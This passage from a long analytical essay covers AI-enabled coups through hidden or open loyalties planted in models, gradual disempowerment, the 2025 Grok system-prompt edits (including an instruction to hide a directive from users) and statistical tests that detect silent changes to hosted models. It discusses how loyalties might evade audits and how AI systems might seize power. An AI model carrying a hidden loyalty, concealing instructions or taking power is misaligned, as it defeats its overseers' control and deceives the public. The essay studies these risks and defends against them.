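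But Davidson also admits that an army would probably have hundreds of different AI systems controlling different equipment. Contractors would review the designs, and armies already look for foreign sabotage. Extending one person's control across all these systems might be impossible. A head of state has less of this problem because his government already owns the equipment.

Legal duties constrain companies and presidents only if someone enforces them, and an open loyalty might not be illegal. Davidson thinks the American constitution is clearly meant to limit the president's control of the army, but he isn't confident that its wording forbids robots that obey the president alone, since the framers never imagined them. Forethought adds that planting a hidden loyalty may not be a crime in itself. A developer that had promised its customers a neutral system would presumably be held liable for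 fraud or breach of contract, but only if somebody discovered the loyalty.

Insiders are important because a developer's employees currently talk to friends, change jobs and read one another's code, so if an executive asked them to help with a coup, the press would very likely report it. Forethought replies that automation could reduce the number of people who need to know about the plan. This seems right, though it depends on a company replacing nearly all its researchers, and those who remained would have good reason to ask what the AI systems were doing.

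Stored copies of a model are a further risk for anyone who secretly builds loyalty into it. Davidson points out that somebody might test one five years later, using methods that didn't exist when the company trained it. Outsiders exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating in roughly this way. A politician who openly demands loyal systems has no secret to protect, which is one reason to take open loyalty more seriously than hidden loyalty.

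The last objection is that the system might not obey. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, argued that an executive who had taught a model to hide one loyalty should worry that it was hiding another. Heads of AI companies have comfortable lives, and Filan thought few would accept a 5 percent chance that the model would take power for itself.

Davidson wasn't convinced. A company that sells a model has already decided that it is probably safe, and training it to serve the chief executive needn't make it more likely to betray him. The odds support Davidson up to a point. If the plotter counts betrayal as zero and his present life as 1, and thinks nothing else can go wrong, a 5 percent risk deters him only if he values success at less than

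1 / 0.95 ≈ 1.05

Somebody who badly wants power would value it more than that. But Filan added that a plotter would have to get armies and ministries to adopt the model faster than caution allowed, and Davidson accepted that this gives some hope. Forethought also notes that a mistaken plotter could still do harm, since his coup might succeed and the AI systems might then seize power themselves.

When asked how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the United States, Davidson said 10 percent and called the figure "very made up". He then imagined two uncertain steps at about 40 percent each, which would give 16 percent, and wondered whether to add the company route to the presidential one. These estimates show that he takes the risk seriously, but they don't measure it. 80,000 Hours ranks the risk among the world's most pressing problems, but accepts that AI may never become capable enough, that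 automated research may speed up progress only a little, and that voters, courts and the press may respond well enough.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose the protection of being needed without anyone plotting against them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These institutions also depend on human work and thought, which gives them some reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has held in every society so far.

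Kulveit and colleagues give the example of coffee. A customer can buy a cup because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and she has money mainly because she works too. Pay for labour has been around 60 percent of American output for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70 percent. If AI did most of the work, without large-scale redistribution, pay for labour would shrink, and so would customers' influence over what the economy produces.

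Competition would drive the change, because a company that lets AI choose its suppliers and investments may beat one that waits for human approval, and the slower company would then have to copy it or lose business. Governments would come to rely on taxes from AI profits instead of wages, which would give them less practical reason to listen to citizens. Forethought compares this with the "resource curse", in which governments that live off oil or minerals often become less accountable. The companies could also spend some of their new wealth on influencing laws and public opinion, making it harder for citizens to protect their own position through the state.

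People might not notice for a long time, because they could lose influence while living well. Suppose the economy triples from 100 to 300 and labour's share falls from 60 to 20 percent. Total pay is then

0.2 × 300 = 60

exactly what it was before. Workers can buy as much as they used to, but they now direct a fifth of the economy's income instead of three-fifths. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to afford necessities because AI systems had outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

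Retired people are a counterexample. They do little paid work, yet many democracies treat them rather well, largely because they vote. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Voting can evidently protect people whose labour a government doesn't need. But governments that pay pensions still depend on working-age people, who expect to retire one day. It is unclear whether voting would protect people as well if the state needed almost nobody.

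Another reason for doubt is that earlier machines also replaced workers, yet labour's share of output hardly changed. Kulveit and colleagues answer that those machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complex ones, whereas AI might do nearly all mental work better than people. Their argument rests on reasoning about incentives, and the stable labour share they cite is not evidence that the process has begun.

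In a coup, an identifiable person decides what happens to everyone else and could decide otherwise, but in the most extreme form of gradual disempowerment, nobody has that choice. The pension company's chief executive might dislike how her AI systems invest, but if she took the decisions back, her funds could fall behind and her customers could leave. The AI company might face the same pressure from its own rivals. No person's will prevails, so in Weber's terms no one has power over anyone else. A period of concentrated human power could still come first, with a few owners in charge until the systems became too fast and complicated for them to direct.

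The difference matters because measures against one problem may do nothing about the other, or make it worse. Competition among several developers is a good defence against a single ruler, but it also drives gradual disempowerment. AI systems that refuse illegitimate orders won't prevent gradual disempowerment if nobody gives such orders. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it, and that making each AI system do what its designer intends would not be enough.

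### Loyalty audits and several suppliers

To help prevent coups, Forethought proposes that independent auditors look for hidden loyalties with full access to a model's internals, training data, training code and the history of changes to that code. If a company won't allow this, its own staff could do the deeper checks and outsiders could do the rest, but the people with the best access would then work for the person under suspicion.

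Other measures would make a hidden loyalty harder to plant. Different teams could control different stages of training, several people could review each piece of code, and trusted outsiders could keep a digital fingerprint of the finished model to detect later tampering. Davidson also suggests that companies deposit a copy of each model's weights somewhere secure, where auditors could test it again as their methods improved. The fingerprint would confirm that the deposited copy matched the one in use, but it would not reveal a loyalty that was there from the beginning, so audits would still be needed.

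Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent developers. Davidson imagines a military robot that one company's model controls and another's can shut down. Suppose each model has a 5 percent chance of serving some plotter, independently of the other. The chance that both do is

0.05² = 0.0025

or one in 400, and they would also have to serve the same plotter. But either model could now stop the robot in the middle of a battle, and the chance that at least one is disloyal is

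1 − 0.95² = 0.0975

almost double the risk with a single supplier. A state that fears a coup may accept this, while one that fears an invasion may not.

The robots' manufacturers would also have to design them with different developers' AI, or one developer could compromise them all. A second supplier offers little protection against a head of state who can give orders to both.

### Training systems to refuse

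Soldiers and officials can protect the public by refusing illegal orders, and designers could train AI systems to do the same. Forethought proposes that AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help anyone plant a hidden loyalty or bypass a developer's security. It also proposes that systems used in government should not serve a party's interests. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 similarly prohibits Claude from helping anyone seize illegitimate control over society, even if Anthropic asks.

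In the earlier calculation, a thousand copies of one model were dangerous because they might all obey. If training them to refuse works, they will all do so, which is a better safeguard than a thousand frightened conscripts. But refusal would depend on a few training decisions rather than many people's consciences, so if the training fails or somebody reverses it, there may be no dissenting copy.

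A system would also have to recognise a coup from the small part it was helping with, and that part could look legitimate. Lobbying is legal, for example, and defenders have to find security flaws before they can fix them. Forethought therefore wants developers to log how people use powerful models and have staff review the patterns afterwards. This would catch misuse that no single conversation reveals, but it would also give operators even more knowledge of their users.

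Unclear laws are harder to deal with. Forethought considers three ways for a system to interpret them and finds a danger in each:

- Following what the rule's author intended would give the author too much power, since he might have intentions that nobody else could read in the text.
- Deferring to a committee would allow the committee itself to stage a coup.
- Relying on the text alone would reward whoever found a loophole.

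Davidson suggests that a system could predict how supreme court judges would rule if they were acting in good faith. This might work in most disputes, but in a constitutional crisis people may disagree about who is acting in good faith.

Too much obedience to the law could also do harm. Filan pointed out that the United States began by illegally separating from Britain, and that people in an authoritarian country may have good reason to break away, which a law-abiding robot army would prevent. Davidson hadn't worked out how much good lawbreaking has done, and he conceded that even a careful version of the rule might entrench too much of the existing order.

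Forethought argues that safeguards are useful even though a leader who wants to seize power may remove them, because he can't rewrite a supplier's contract alone, other powerful people would resist, and many would-be plotters act only if an easy opportunity appears. 80,000 Hours warns that the remedies can also backfire. Closer government oversight of AI companies would make a coup by an executive harder but could make one by officials easier, and publicity about the danger could persuade some people to seize power before their rivals do.

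Human soldiers can decide which side to take when a crisis comes. Davidson argues that once a state has automated its army, the way it trained the AI systems will already have determined which side they take, at least implicitly, even if the state left that question open.

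## How few people decide inside a developer, and what restrains them

Early on 14 May 2025, someone at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, rewrote part of the system prompt for its assistant, Grok. Grok then began telling users of X, Musk's social network, about "white genocide" in South Africa, often when they had asked about something else. xAI said the edit broke its own rules, so a single employee had apparently changed a widely used assistant against the company's will. Market-share figures count a company like xAI as one actor, so they don't reflect this kind of individual control.

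The number of people who have to agree to a change depends on which part of the system is being changed. Retraining a large model takes a team, and many of its members would at least know what they were training the model to do. One person with access can edit a system prompt, unless the company requires someone else to approve the edit.

### Grok's instructions in May and July 2025

xAI did have an approval process in May 2025, and whoever made the edit got round it, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The company's statement, which IT-Online reproduces, said the edit had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have a team watch Grok's answers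 around the clock. It didn't name the employee, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone senior knew. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

The changes that summer followed complaints from Musk. In June, Grok told an X user that right-wing violence in America tends to be more deadly, which several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. When another user asked about the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Grok named misinformation. WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and that the new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's causes.

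In early July, xAI told Grok to give politically incorrect answers and, as Fortune (2025) reported, to assume that some information from the media was biased. The instruction about the media ended with "No need to repeat this to the user", according to MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster*. Within days, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in posts quoted by PolitiFact. xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the instruction to be politically incorrect. In a statement on 12 July, xAI said a change to the code around the model had fed Grok outdated instructions for 16 hours and made it echo extremist posts by X users. Three days later, xAI restored a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers.

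The promise to publish the prompts helped, because journalists found the instruction about the media in xAI's own files within days. But a published file can't prove that the running system uses only that text. MS NOW pointed out that xAI might also have adjusted Grok privately.

### Forty-one questions, asked of successive versions

To test how much the prompts mattered, *New York Times* reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through its API with the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that when asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to say with the May prompt and named the left with the July prompt.

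By 11 July, the answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the *Times*, quoted in FlowingData (2025). So at least 21 answers moved in the direction Musk wanted, and roughly 14 moved away from it.

Changing only the prompt is a good way to isolate its effect, and it is close to what Dahl's measure of power requires. This method can't detect anything that xAI changed by retraining, though, or show whether readers believed the answers. xAI also sold businesses a version without these instructions, called Unprompted Grok, which answered the same questions much more neutrally. The slant in 2025 therefore came largely from the instructions.

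The order of events is strong evidence of Musk's influence. He complained in public and promised a fix, and Grok's instructions and answers then changed within days or weeks. But his control was imprecise. Francis's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* quotes the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who observed that Grok criticised Musk every day although Musk wanted to control it. Digital Watch's *Musk’s influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate* reports that later edits moved Grok back towards neutrality.

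Outsiders still don't know who wrote the July instructions or whether any employee objected. An owner may also influence a model's answers without giving an instruction. In July 2025, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before giving an opinion on a controversial subject. xAI explained that the model had information identifying xAI as its developer, so it searched for the company's or Musk's views. If that is right, Musk's views shaped the answers without his asking.

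By 2026 xAI was advertising Grok's politics. Newsmax's *Musk* (2026) reports that when xAI released a test version of Grok 4.2 in February, Musk posted screenshots in which only Grok answered "No" when asked whether America was built on stolen land, and declared that "Grok must win" against "woke" rivals. An xAI spokesperson called it the only non-woke AI in existence, according to Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*. It's hard to call this power over people who pick Grok for its politics, since they are getting what they want, but people on X who read Grok's replies to other users haven't made that choice.

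A test before the 2026 American elections suggests that political slant is no longer limited to consumer products. Antipov (2026), in *Grok за республиканцев, GPT за демократов*, reports that ordinary chatbots refused to give political advice, but through the API Grok favoured Republicans and OpenAI's GPT favoured Democrats. The two diverged in more than 90 percent of cases. A company using the API could therefore build a product with a political leaning that users of the ordinary apps would never have seen. The result is weak evidence of owners' influence, because a model can pick up a political leaning from its training text without anyone ordering it.

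### Votes, boards and trusts

An executive who orders a change can usually keep his job only as long as the board lets him, so it matters who chooses the board. Founders often keep that power through shares with ten votes each, while the public buys shares with one. If the founders own a fraction f of all shares, they have a majority of the votes when

10f > 1 − f

that is, when f is more than 1/11, or about 9 percent.

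| Company | Who has the deciding votes | Fewest people who can choose most of the board |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, which owns Grok | Musk, about 85% | 1 |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, about 60% in 2025 | 1 |
| Alphabet, which owns Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together just over half in 2025 | 2 |
| Anthropic | A trust for most directors, seven founders for the others | 3, if the trust has five members and a simple majority decides |
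| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, for all directors | A majority of the Foundation's board |

SpaceX took over xAI in 2026 and later renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence. The figure for Musk comes from Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company* and applies to the time just before SpaceX sold shares to the public.

Anthropic's seven co-founders hold one special share through a company called Founder LLC. That share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many ordinary shares the public buys. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so four founders can outvote all the other shareholders together. Two of the seven are Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, so if they vote together they need only two more founders for a majority.

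A Long-Term Benefit Trust, not the founders, elects and removes most of the board. Its members have no financial stake in the company. The trust can't dismiss Amodei directly, but it can appoint directors who would, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* But under the trust's original design, described in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a large enough majority of shareholders could change its terms without the trustees' consent. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's 2026 prospectus, thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Once most of the founders have left and their special share has lapsed, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which makes a quick takeover of the board harder.

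After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit Foundation held about a quarter of the company's shares and could appoint and remove every company director. Nearly the same people sat on both boards at the time, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, so the Foundation's directors were mostly overseeing themselves. Under terms agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, a Foundation safety committee can hold back the release of a model.

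A board's legal right to dismiss someone may not work in practice. OpenAI's non-profit board fired Altman in November 2023, reportedly in part over safety. Fortune (2026) recounts that the board took him back after nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Their departure would have left the directors in charge of a company with almost no staff.

A trust that worked as designed could also be a problem, because nobody elects the trustees. Unilever gave the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's an independent board. The law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune that the board's members were hard to remove and could do whatever they wanted, however much it hurt Unilever. People who trust Anthropic's trustees more than its investors will like the trustees' independence, but it would also protect bad trustees.

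In February 2026, Amodei told an Indian podcast that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power, which had come about "almost by accident", as Gupta reported for Mint. His testimony is useful because he sees from the inside how few people make the decisions. But the admission also suits Anthropic, which presents itself as the responsible company, and the prospectus it drew up later that year gave its founders 50.1 percent of the votes. His remark is not evidence of how anyone has used the power.

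### Who writes the rules for a model's behaviour

Employees write both OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Amanda Askell is the main author of the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026. The credited contributors include Chris Olah and Jared Kaplan, two of the founders who share control of the special vote. OpenAI has asked the public for comments, and in 2025 it surveyed about a thousand people in various countries and adopted some of their preferences. Each company decides which suggestions to accept and can revise its document at any time without users' consent.

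The documents also don't cover everything the companies build. Anthropic's constitution applies to its general-access Claude models, and the company says some models for specialised uses don't fully fit it. A model built for a particular customer may therefore follow different rules.

Anyone can test a model against its developer's published rules, but outside testers usually have no right to see the training data or the live system prompt. In *SpecEval* (2025), Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues checked 16 models against more than a hundred statements from their developers' rules and found gaps in compliance of up to 20 percent. They could not tell from the models' answers whether a gap was deliberate.

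The companies have more data, and they grade themselves. OpenAI told Fox News that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses show detectable political bias. Most of those responses have nothing to do with politics. If 1 percent of them do, and all the bias is in that 1 percent, the rate among political answers could be as high as

0.01 / 1 = 1 percent

That may still be a good result, but an outsider would need OpenAI's records to check it.

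Even an imperfect document gives critics a standard to hold a company to. When ChatGPT takes sides, a journalist can quote the Model Spec's promise of objectivity to OpenAI. Such promises restrain a company less if it can rewrite them before anyone notices a breach, so dated copies of earlier versions are useful.

### What employees, investors and customers can stop

Employees can stop work that needs many of them. OpenAI's employees got Altman reinstated in 2023, though in doing so they overruled the people whose job was to restrain him. Employees have much less chance of stopping a prompt edit, which may be finished before most of them hear of it. In a lawsuit filed on 1 December 2026, New Mexico alleges that employees and testers repeatedly warned xAI and Musk that Grok tended to produce sexual images of children and of adults who hadn't consented. Infobae's *Demandan a Elon Musk y xAI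 por crear imágenes explícitas de niños* (2026) reports the state's claim that the company's leaders dismissed or ignored the warnings. No court has yet tested these claims.

An employee whose warning fails can go to the authorities or the press. California's 2025 transparency law protects staff who assess the worst risks, but only if they report a catastrophic danger. It wouldn't protect an engineer who objects to a slanted answer about taxes.

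SpaceX's investors can do very little to restrain Elon Musk, and it is almost impossible to remove him without his support. Mint reports that Texas law lets the company bar lawsuits by shareholders who together hold less than 3 percent of its stock. At a valuation of 1.5 trillion dollars, a 3 percent stake would cost 45 billion dollars. Investors also have to take disputes to arbitration, so they can't combine in a class action. SpaceX defended the arrangement in its prospectus by calling Musk a driving force behind its growth. At Tesla, his car company, Musk once said that he wanted enough control to steer the company well, but that shareholders should still be able to remove him if he went mad.

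Meta similarly pushed back against activist shareholders who raised children's safety at annual meetings for years. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to 18 billion dollars to resolve concerns over the issue, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Giving investors more say might not make users safer, though. Shareholders may want more advertising in an assistant's answers, and Anthropic warns its shareholders that its decisions may lower the value of their shares.

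Customers can stop a developer from doing things they notice and dislike. Anthropic stopped hiding its limit on Claude Fable 5 after customers and researchers objected, but they knew about the limit only because the company had disclosed it. Customers are a poor restraint on a slant they enjoy, and Musk's advertising for Grok suggests that some customers enjoy one.

### Courts, auditors and voluntary promises

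Courts can order a company to change its product or pay for the harm, but usually long after the company made its decision. xAI gave all users Grok's image tools in December 2025, and within weeks people were using them to make sexual images of real people. Virginia and Oregon sued in November 2026, and New Mexico followed a week later. New Mexico is asking for a permanent injunction and 5,000 dollars for each wilful violation, according to Anews' *Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok child sexual abuse material* (2026). The injunction matters more, because a thousand violations would cost five million dollars, which is trivial for SpaceX.

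In its complaint, Virginia quotes Grok's published system prompts, in which xAI instructed Grok to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" don't necessarily mean a person is under age. xAI had promised openness in May 2025, and 18 months later the prompts it published gave state lawyers evidence against it. The company says it acted promptly against misuse and works with the authorities, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*. Musk said in January that he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made.

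Governments acted much faster by closing their markets. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok, and other countries opened investigations. Grok then allowed only paying users to make or edit images. Virginia argues that this merely made the abuse profitable.

An auditor could find a problem before anyone sues. Illinois's SB 315 and California's auditing laws of 2026 are attempts to make outside checks a legal duty. The problems an audit can stop depend on what the auditor has to examine. An auditor checking whether a company follows its own plan for catastrophic risks would overlook Grok's instruction about biased media. Comparing the live system prompt with the approved text could reveal an unauthorised edit, but an annual visit would miss an edit that lasted a few hours. For prompts, a permanent log that insiders can't alter would probably do more than an inspection.

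Some checks are voluntary promises. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). All five developers in the table signed, but nobody can enforce the accord in court. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company, according to thezvi, though it won't slow its development unless the whole industry does. Dismissing an inconvenient auditor would look bad, which may deter a company that needs customers' trust but would be a weak deterrent for an owner who can't lose his job and doesn't mind bad publicity.

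### When the state makes its own demands

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates wants governments to take charge of AI. In December 2026, he told *The Economist* that history will be "stunned" by how much power Amodei, Altman and Musk hold, and that individual companies can no longer moderate the technology, according to Hindustan Times' *‘History will be stunned’*. He had claimed in August that people who understand AI are very worried in private but keep quiet to protect their fundraising. Weise reports in *Big Tech downplaying grave AI risks for profit, warns Bill Gates* that he also conceded he might be a flawed messenger, given his wealth and Microsoft's record of abusing a monopoly. Gates knows many of the people involved, which makes his account worth hearing, but others can't check it because he named nobody who had confided in him.

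Anthropic's dispute with the American defence department earlier that year is a reason to be careful with his remedy. The department used Claude under a contract worth up to 200 million dollars, but Anthropic refused to let it use the model for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the department be allowed to use Claude for any lawful purpose and set a deadline in late February 2026, which Anthropic let pass.

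The government had a good argument. Americans had elected the president, not Amodei, and a supplier that can forbid lawful operations has power over the armed forces. Generals may reasonably not want to depend on a company's moral judgment in a war. Anthropic could answer that a seller may decide what it sells, that surveillance law predates AI that can read everybody's records at once, and that its models weren't reliable enough to choose targets alone.

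According to Askhoma's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*, Hegseth sanctioned Anthropic under two supply-chain laws, though he could have bought from another company. The sanctions put pressure on other military contractors to drop Claude too. On 27 August, a federal court in California ruled that the supply-chain designation was unlawful retaliation (AllMind, *Anthropic IPO Preview*, 2026).

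If Anthropic had given in, the decision about surveillance would have passed from a few executives to a few officials, and the citizens whose records were at stake would have had no more control than before. The demand resembled the one in Forethought's scenario, where a head of state insists on AI systems that obey him.

A government's purchases can reward political loyalty too. After Grok answered "yes" to whether Trump was right to authorise a strike on Iran, Katie Miller, a former government adviser, posted that it was clear which AI the military should use. Her post isn't evidence that any official chose a model for its politics, but a developer who wanted military contracts could take it as a reason to train its model to give answers that favour the government.

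The court could stop the government from punishing Anthropic, but it couldn't make the government buy Claude. Hours after Anthropic's deadline passed, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its models for the department's classified networks. OpenAI said it contained similar limits on surveillance and weapons. Outsiders haven't seen the whole contract, so they can't tell whether the department agreed to the same terms it had refused from Anthropic.

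## Signs that separate concentrated control from ordinary market concentration

Outsiders can't read OpenAI's contract with the defence department or the instructions behind most assistants. But they can judge how competitive the market is by counting sellers and comparing prices. They can also ask an assistant the same question on two different days, or about two different companies, and compare the answers, which can show whether someone is using control over the system. Someone can use such control even in a competitive market.

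### The market in 2026

By most ordinary signs, the market for language models is competitive. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of companies developing language models rose from 9 to 47, the number of models on offer rose from 22 to 453, and quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 percent. A customer's bill may still rise, because agents process far more text per task. For example, a firm whose agents process six times as much text at a fifth of the old price pays 20 percent more.

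The leading model also changes often. The research group Epoch AI counted 17 changes between February 2024 and June 2026, or about one every seven weeks. A change is better evidence of competition when the new leading model comes from a different company. The OECD looks at which models offer the best quality for their price. Three years ago, two developers had a model in that group, and now eight do. Models typically stay in the group for only a few months.

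Market shares are harder to find, and some of the best-known figures come from investors in the companies being measured. Menlo Ventures, a large investor in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic had 40 percent of businesses' spending on language models, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. Early in 2026, a survey by Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, put OpenAI first. The difference may not reflect bias, since the two firms surveyed different companies. But Menlo's figures give an HHI of at least 2,770, while Akimitsu calculated 1,150 from OpenRouter's traffic, so whether the market counts as highly concentrated depends on the source.

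Profits are also hard to interpret, because a developer that charges loyal customers high prices can still report a loss if it spends the money on training its next model. Profits further up the supply chain are easier to interpret. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, kept about 75 cents of every dollar of sales after direct costs in the financial year that ended in January 2025, which suggests considerable market power.

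The OECD expects the risks to competition to grow even though the AI market is currently dynamic. In 2023 three companies had 74 percent of the global cloud market, and Nvidia had 90 percent of the market for graphics processors. Companies that own both a cloud and a model can favour their own model, bundle it with other products, and make it costly for customers to leave. Many companies can therefore compete for customers today while the inputs they need become harder to get.

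Prices and market shares would not show a change in how an assistant behaves. If OpenAI edited ChatGPT's instructions tonight to favour one politician, both would be the same tomorrow.

### Seven signs of concentrated control

The table lists seven measurements that could detect control. The middle column gives the expected reading for a seller that is merely large, meaning it has a high market share but its users can notice changes and leave.

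| Sign | Measurement | Expected from a merely large seller | Existing data | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders find changes nobody announced | Share of detected changes without a public notice | It gives notice as often as small sellers do | Good for hosts of open-weight models, thin for popular assistants | A repair or new hardware altered the answers |
| Few users leave after learning of a harmful change | Extra departures among affected users | Many go to a rival | Mostly in companies' private records | Users think the change is trivial |
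| Separate products shift together | Dates on which each brand's answers to a fixed test change | Brands change on different dates | A few coincidences | Several hosts retired the same old model |
| Answers favour the operator | Paired questions that swap the company's name | No difference | Several studies from 2025 and 2026 | The model favours whatever identity its prompt gives it |
| Recovery after a cut-off is slow | Days until a customer regains 90 percent of earlier output | A few days, using a rival | Very little in public | The customer never prepared |
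| Internal models pull away from public ones | Months between a capability's internal and public use | A short, steady lag | Whatever developers disclose | Another scale gives the opposite trend |
| Few people can approve a change | Fewest people whose agreement puts it into effect | No link to the seller's size | Company statements and known incidents | An emergency rule lets one engineer undo a fault |

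Unannounced changes and favourable answers are evidence that somebody may be using control. How easily users can leave or recover, and how many people's approval is needed, indicate how much control somebody could use. An operator's AI system may therefore pass every test of its answers while the operator still has the unused power that worried Pettit.

### Testing whether a hosted model has changed

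One different answer doesn't show that a model has changed, because assistants choose words partly at random. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, reduce this problem by measuring the probabilities behind the words. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Some services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the text. The test has five steps:

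1. Send the single letter "x" repeatedly, and record the log probabilities for the first token of each reply.
2. Do the same at a later date.
3. Average each token's log probability in each period, and then average the sizes of the differences between the two periods.
4. Mix all the recordings together, split them at random into two groups, and calculate the same figure. Repeat this many times.
5. Count how often a random split gives a difference at least as large as the real one.

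With n tokens, and with aᵢ and bᵢ as token i's average in the earlier and later periods, the figure in step 3 is

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

The random splits show how large S can get through noise alone. Even an unchanged model produces some noise, partly because servers batch requests and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the arithmetic. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits match the real difference, noise is an unlikely explanation.

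Repeated testing itself produces false alarms. An hourly test runs 8,760 times a year, so a 1 percent error rate would mean about 88 false alarms for each model. Chauvin and colleagues therefore counted a change only when S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

Researchers monitored 189 endpoints, each a single model at one hosting company, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. When they asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, while Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details.

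The test detected no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints over a combined 6.9 years of observation. The average rate for all companies, 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, would have produced about six. Suspected changes were more common at several small hosts than at OpenAI, which has the most popular assistant. This is the opposite of what we would expect if larger companies were more secretive. But the test covered only OpenAI's API, not ChatGPT, which has its own instructions and routing. A test that sends only "x" would also miss a limit that applies only to flagged requests, like the one Anthropic planned for Fable 5.

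Only 23 percent of the endpoints that researchers could reach on OpenRouter returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs only the text. At the minimum randomness setting, a model nearly always gives the same first token for a given input. For a few inputs, though, two tokens are almost tied, and the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie. Chauvin and colleagues find such inputs by sending each candidate three times and keeping those that produce different answers. They then check daily whether both tokens still appear.

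Over 23 days, Chauvin and colleagues found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. Together AI had disclosed one of these changes in its public changelog, where it wrote that it was redirecting requests for an old Mistral model to an entirely different one. A tester therefore has to read the host's notices before calling a change silent. Faults can also look like deliberate changes. Chauvin and colleagues note that bugs at Anthropic in 2025 worsened Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, and affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak.

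A host might also save money by secretly sending a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a way to catch this if the tester has a copy of the advertised model. The tester runs each reply through the copy and calculates how surprising the reply would be if that model had written it:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

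Honest hosts use different settings, which can make all their replies somewhat more or less surprising. The tester therefore first finds the level of randomness that brings the batch's scores closest to zero on average. Replies that still score above 3 are suspicious, since only about one in 740 would score that high if the scores followed a normal curve. The tester flags the host if it has more such replies than honest settings would usually produce.

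With 200 requests per test, the *API-TAIL* method wrongly flagged each of 26 honest endpoints at most 6.9 percent of the time. When another model wrote a tenth of the replies, the method detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. It never detected it in one set-up, where the substitute was an older release from the same family. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) instead ranks each hosted reply among replies from the tester's own copy of the model. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. *API-TAIL* reports that this test detected no substitution at the 10 percent level once it had to tolerate honest hosts' settings, though that is a company's comparison of its own method with a competing one.

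A flag from a test like this is weak evidence by itself. Suppose 5 of 100 hosts cheat, and the test catches 69 percent of cheats but also flags 5 percent of honest hosts. It would flag about 3.5 cheats and 4.8 honest hosts, so most of the flagged hosts would be honest. A second test with new prompts would help a great deal if the errors were random, but an honest host with unusual settings might fail every time.

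The substitution tests also require the model's weights, so outsiders can't use them on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The best tests therefore cover systems that relatively few members of the public use directly.

### Paired questions that swap the company's name

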